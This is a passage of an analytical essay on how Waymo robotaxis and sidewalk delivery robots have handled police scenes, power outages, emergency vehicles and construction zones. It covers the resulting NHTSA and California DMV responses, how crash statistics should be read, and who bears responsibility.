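According to El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025), in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*, the police said that they blocked off traffic only after the car had passed and that it had not affected their tactics. The video could still give the impression that the car had driven through a police cordon. Waymo said the car had come to a street that police vehicles were blocking, turned into an open area where other vehicles were driving, and spent no more than 15 seconds nearby.

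The car may therefore not have broken any traffic rules before the officers started shouting. Many drivers would still have turned back when they saw drawn guns, although some were apparently using the same road. Waymo did not say in its statement whether the software had detected anything unusual about the scene.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos put on their hazard lights and stopped before an intersection, while others stopped in the middle of one, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

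In this case, Waymo explained the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up.

A small overload can cause long delays. In a hypothetical example, a team of assistants can answer 30 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, cars get an answer almost immediately. If 40 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait in the road for another 10 minutes.

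Horvitz's calculation for LookOut treats each question separately, which works when one person is reading one email. In a power cut, hundreds of cars become uncertain at once for the same reason, so asking is least useful when the cars do it most. Waymo planned to give the cars information about outages so that they would cross more decisively. That should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a check that might have stopped a car from crossing at a bad moment.

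### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) lists vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

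Morrison gave no dates or places and named no company. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* mentions local reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building in May. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* describes a robotaxi in Austin that froze in front of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting, until an officer drove the robotaxi away. It also reports that emergency service leaders had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding".

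Morrison called the failure to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term usually means that a system falls short even though no part has broken. For example, a car's design is inadequate if the car parks across a fire station's exit while every part works as designed. A failed camera would instead be a malfunction.

He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". After the Los Angeles standoff, Waymo had said that it learns from "unusual events like this one". An armed arrest is unusual for any single trip, but Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 came across an emergency scene, its cars would encounter about 50 a week. A company that size can expect such scenes, so it has less excuse for learning how to handle them only after they happen.

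The letter is less helpful about what a car should do. Morrison wrote that the technology must "get out of the way", which is right for the car in front of the Austin ambulance. But the car on Interstate 280 needed to stay where it was, and the school bus fault came from software that moved cars out of the way too readily. A car has to work out which kind of situation it is in before it can decide whether to move or stay.

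NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It set no deadline for fixing the problem and no test for whether a company had fixed it, so it is hard to judge what the meetings achieved. NHTSA said in its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on national performance standards and new safety guidance. The clearest later results concern Waymo. AutoSpies reports that the hand-signal recall became public partly because NHTSA and the company had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. By then, the traffic break and the new construction-zone incidents had happened.

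According to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), San Francisco's mayor asked the state in July for rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies, after disabled Waymos probably added to Fourth of July traffic jams. Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the area, has written a bill that would require robotaxi companies nationwide to communicate better with first responders.

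### California moves the decision to officials

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some with immediate effect and others to be phased in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can mark an area on an electronic map as closed to driverless vehicles. Companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of being notified.

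With a marked area, the car does not have to make a difficult judgement. A fire chief may know about a gas leak two streets away that no camera on the car could detect. One message also reaches a whole fleet, including cars that are still miles away. Checking afterwards whether a car was inside a marked area at a given time is also much easier than checking whether it responded appropriately to smoke.

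But somebody has to mark the area first. In Los Angeles, the police had not yet blocked the road when the Waymo drove through, and it was gone within 15 seconds. The officers on Interstate 280 were using a moving roadblock and had to improvise when the car tried to pass. Even if an officer had called Waymo and got an answer in 30 seconds, a car at 60 miles an hour would already have travelled half a mile. An ambulance on its way to a patient has a similar problem, since it needs a different stretch of road every few seconds.

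Cars may also be unable to leave when told to. During the power cut, an order to clear a third of San Francisco would have sent them through more dark intersections, where each car might have sent another confirmation request. The staff who answer first responders could face the same backlog, unless the company assigns separate staff to that job. Closing a large area to robotaxis also leaves its residents without them, perhaps when some are trying to get away.

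The rules therefore help most with emergencies that stay in one place for a while, such as a large fire, and with events that officials know about in advance. During the first few minutes of anything else, the car still has to recognise what is happening.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) seems to accept this. Its new powers also let it restrict where a company may operate, and on 11 November it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who based that finding on repeated incursions into construction zones, although the department also cited the traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports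 that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

### Incident counts and rates

Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its safety record. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. Waymo also said that the November encounters on Route 101 were "largely isolated incidents" and involved no collisions or injuries. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the two recalls as "standard steps" as it expands into more complex driving.

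Crash counts cannot refute this, because they depend on how much the cars drive. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell. For example, if a fleet has 10 crashes in 2 million miles one year and 30 crashes in 10 million miles the next, its crashes triple but its rate falls from 5 to 3 per million miles.

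Comparing companies also requires their mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes (94%) with autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, up to 19 November. Waymo's crash rate per mile would be less than half that of the other companies combined if it drove 97% of the autonomous miles, but more than double if it drove 85%. The counts also don't show who was at fault.

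The crash rate, however, doesn't measure what Morrison was complaining about. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for three minutes may never touch anything, so the delay appears nowhere in the crash data, even if a patient dies because of it. Measuring this behaviour would take a count of failures and a count of the occasions when a car could have failed, which statisticians call exposure. The published figures tend to include one or the other:

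| Situation | Failures | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signals, 20 December 2025 | Not given | More than 7,000 crossed |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Stopped school buses, September to November 2025 | 12 citations | Not given |

Judging the eleven incursions requires knowing how many closed lanes the cars came across, since eleven in 50 would be a far worse record than eleven in 50,000. Similarly, emergency services may be right that they see more failures than before even if the cars have not become worse, because a growing fleet encounters more emergencies.

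Incident reports are also a biased sample. Millions of people watched a Waymo mishandle an encounter with the highway patrol, but few would share a video of one waiting behind a patrol car, or of a human driver making the same mistake. Some failures probably go unfilmed. California's new rules require companies to report miles travelled, hard braking and cars that become immobilised. These data could be used to calculate stoppages per mile, but not the share of emergency scenes that cars handled badly. To measure that share, companies would have to log every encounter with flashing lights, cones or an officer directing traffic, including the uneventful ones.

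An average rate would still not show that these failures cluster. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars run on shared software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day. Five drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April, seven entered closed lanes on 18 May, and three did so on 5 November. A crew that has prepared for one stray car may not be ready for several.

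Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that the data show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often "can't understand context". A good crash record is a strong reason to keep robotaxis on the road, but it is little evidence that they will let a fire crew through.

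### Who yields on the sidewalk

Sidewalk delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, but they share a narrower space with people on foot. In late August 2026, Becca Ostien found at least a dozen Coco delivery robots jammed together on North Clark Street in Chicago. In CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*, she says those in the middle seemed to be trying to get out while those at the ends stood still. Coco Robotics apologised and said that several robots leaving their station had been rerouted at once. It said it had cleared the jam within minutes and added safeguards.

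"Without agile feet, no one could have gotten by," said Ostien, who regularly runs along that road. A wheelchair user could not have squeezed past or stepped off the kerb, and might have had to go back to the last ramp and continue in the road among the cars. A jam of a few minutes that is a nuisance to a runner can therefore endanger a wheelchair user, and a company that measured only how long its robots blocked the sidewalk would miss the difference.

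Stopping is the usual safe response for a slow robot, but a robot that stops on a sidewalk becomes an obstacle. In *Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou (2025) studied how people want robots to correct their own bad behaviour in narrow spaces, and found that people strongly preferred the robot to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. Zhou's field observations also indicate that people expect a robot to adapt more where the path is narrow. However, a dozen robots on one sidewalk have no room to move aside, so the company has to prevent that situation when it plans their routes.

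A law can set right-of-way rules for robots without resolving a larger disagreement about them. On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, after she stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot and refused to move. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, a 2020 Pennsylvania law classifies such robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crosswalks, and the robots must yield to pedestrians and cyclists.

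Under that rule, the robot had to give way to Marvin. But a rule about yielding is meant for two parties who both want to get past, and she wanted the robot to stay where it was. Police cited her for disorderly conduct after she refused repeated instructions to move. She had been blocking robots for months, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, to protest their effects on jobs, pedestrian safety, privacy and public space. She told CNN she had assumed her rights outranked the robot's.

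The robot has no interests to weigh against those of the woman who blocked it. But she also delayed a customer waiting for lunch and a company with an order to deliver, and they have some claim to use the street too. It seems reasonable for police to end a blockade eventually, as they might if she had stood in front of a courier's bicycle. But that doesn't answer her objection that nobody asked her whether the robots should be there.

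A city can't get every passer-by's consent to robots on its streets, and pedestrians never individually agreed to cars or bicycles either. The city can decide on their behalf, as Chicago did with its pilot programme, which residents have since petitioned to pause. But because these people can't opt out, the city owes them more than a company owes its customers. At a minimum, the robots should leave enough room for a wheelchair. The people they affect should also have a real say in whether the programme continues, and a number to call when stalled delivery robots block their way, for example if they use a wheelchair and can't get past. California already requires driverless vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

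### Who is responsible for a misjudged moment

When a human driver blocks an ambulance, the police know whom to fine. A robotaxi's passenger usually has no control over the car. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée when it drove into a freeway construction zone in May, told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. Responsibility for a robotaxi's actions could instead fall on the software maker, the service operator, the remote assistants or the authorities who manage the road.

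Waymo is both the maker and the operator of its robotaxis, and it owns the cars covered by its recall reports. It released the software that made cars drive on beside school buses. It also set up its confirmation requests during its early deployment and, by its own account, had not yet adapted them to its current scale when the power failed. Waymo was responsible for both decisions. Responsibility will be harder to trace where one firm builds a robot, another operates it and a third brands it. A city could avoid disputes over who is responsible by making one of the firms answerable as a condition of the permit.

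Remote assistants generally give the car guidance or approve its proposed moves rather than steering it. An assistant who carelessly approves a dangerous move bears some of the blame, but the company decides how many cars each assistant handles, how good the video is and how long they have to answer. In the power cut, the delays came from too many requests, which faster assistants would not have solved. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Markey (2026) reports that qualifications and standards for connection delays varied between companies, and that they refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. Without those figures, an investigator may blame the software for a person's mistake, or the reverse.

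Cities and road agencies are responsible for the information they control. The closures that Waymos drove into in Phoenix in April had been planned in advance, so an agency that failed to publish such a closure would share the blame for what followed. So would an official who marked the wrong street as closed. But a company should not be able to excuse its car because nobody had marked the area. Officers making an armed arrest already have enough to do, and accepting that excuse would turn their power to warn robotaxis away into a duty to supervise them.

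Most of the responsibility should therefore fall on the company that puts the cars on the road. It chooses where they drive, earns the fares and can correct every car at once, which no police officer or remote assistant can do. Under California's new rules, police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. A penalty designed for a single driver would probably have little effect on a company this large, but the freeway ban is more costly. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told The New York Times that without freeways Waymo will struggle to serve airports, which he considers a huge part of the value of its business.
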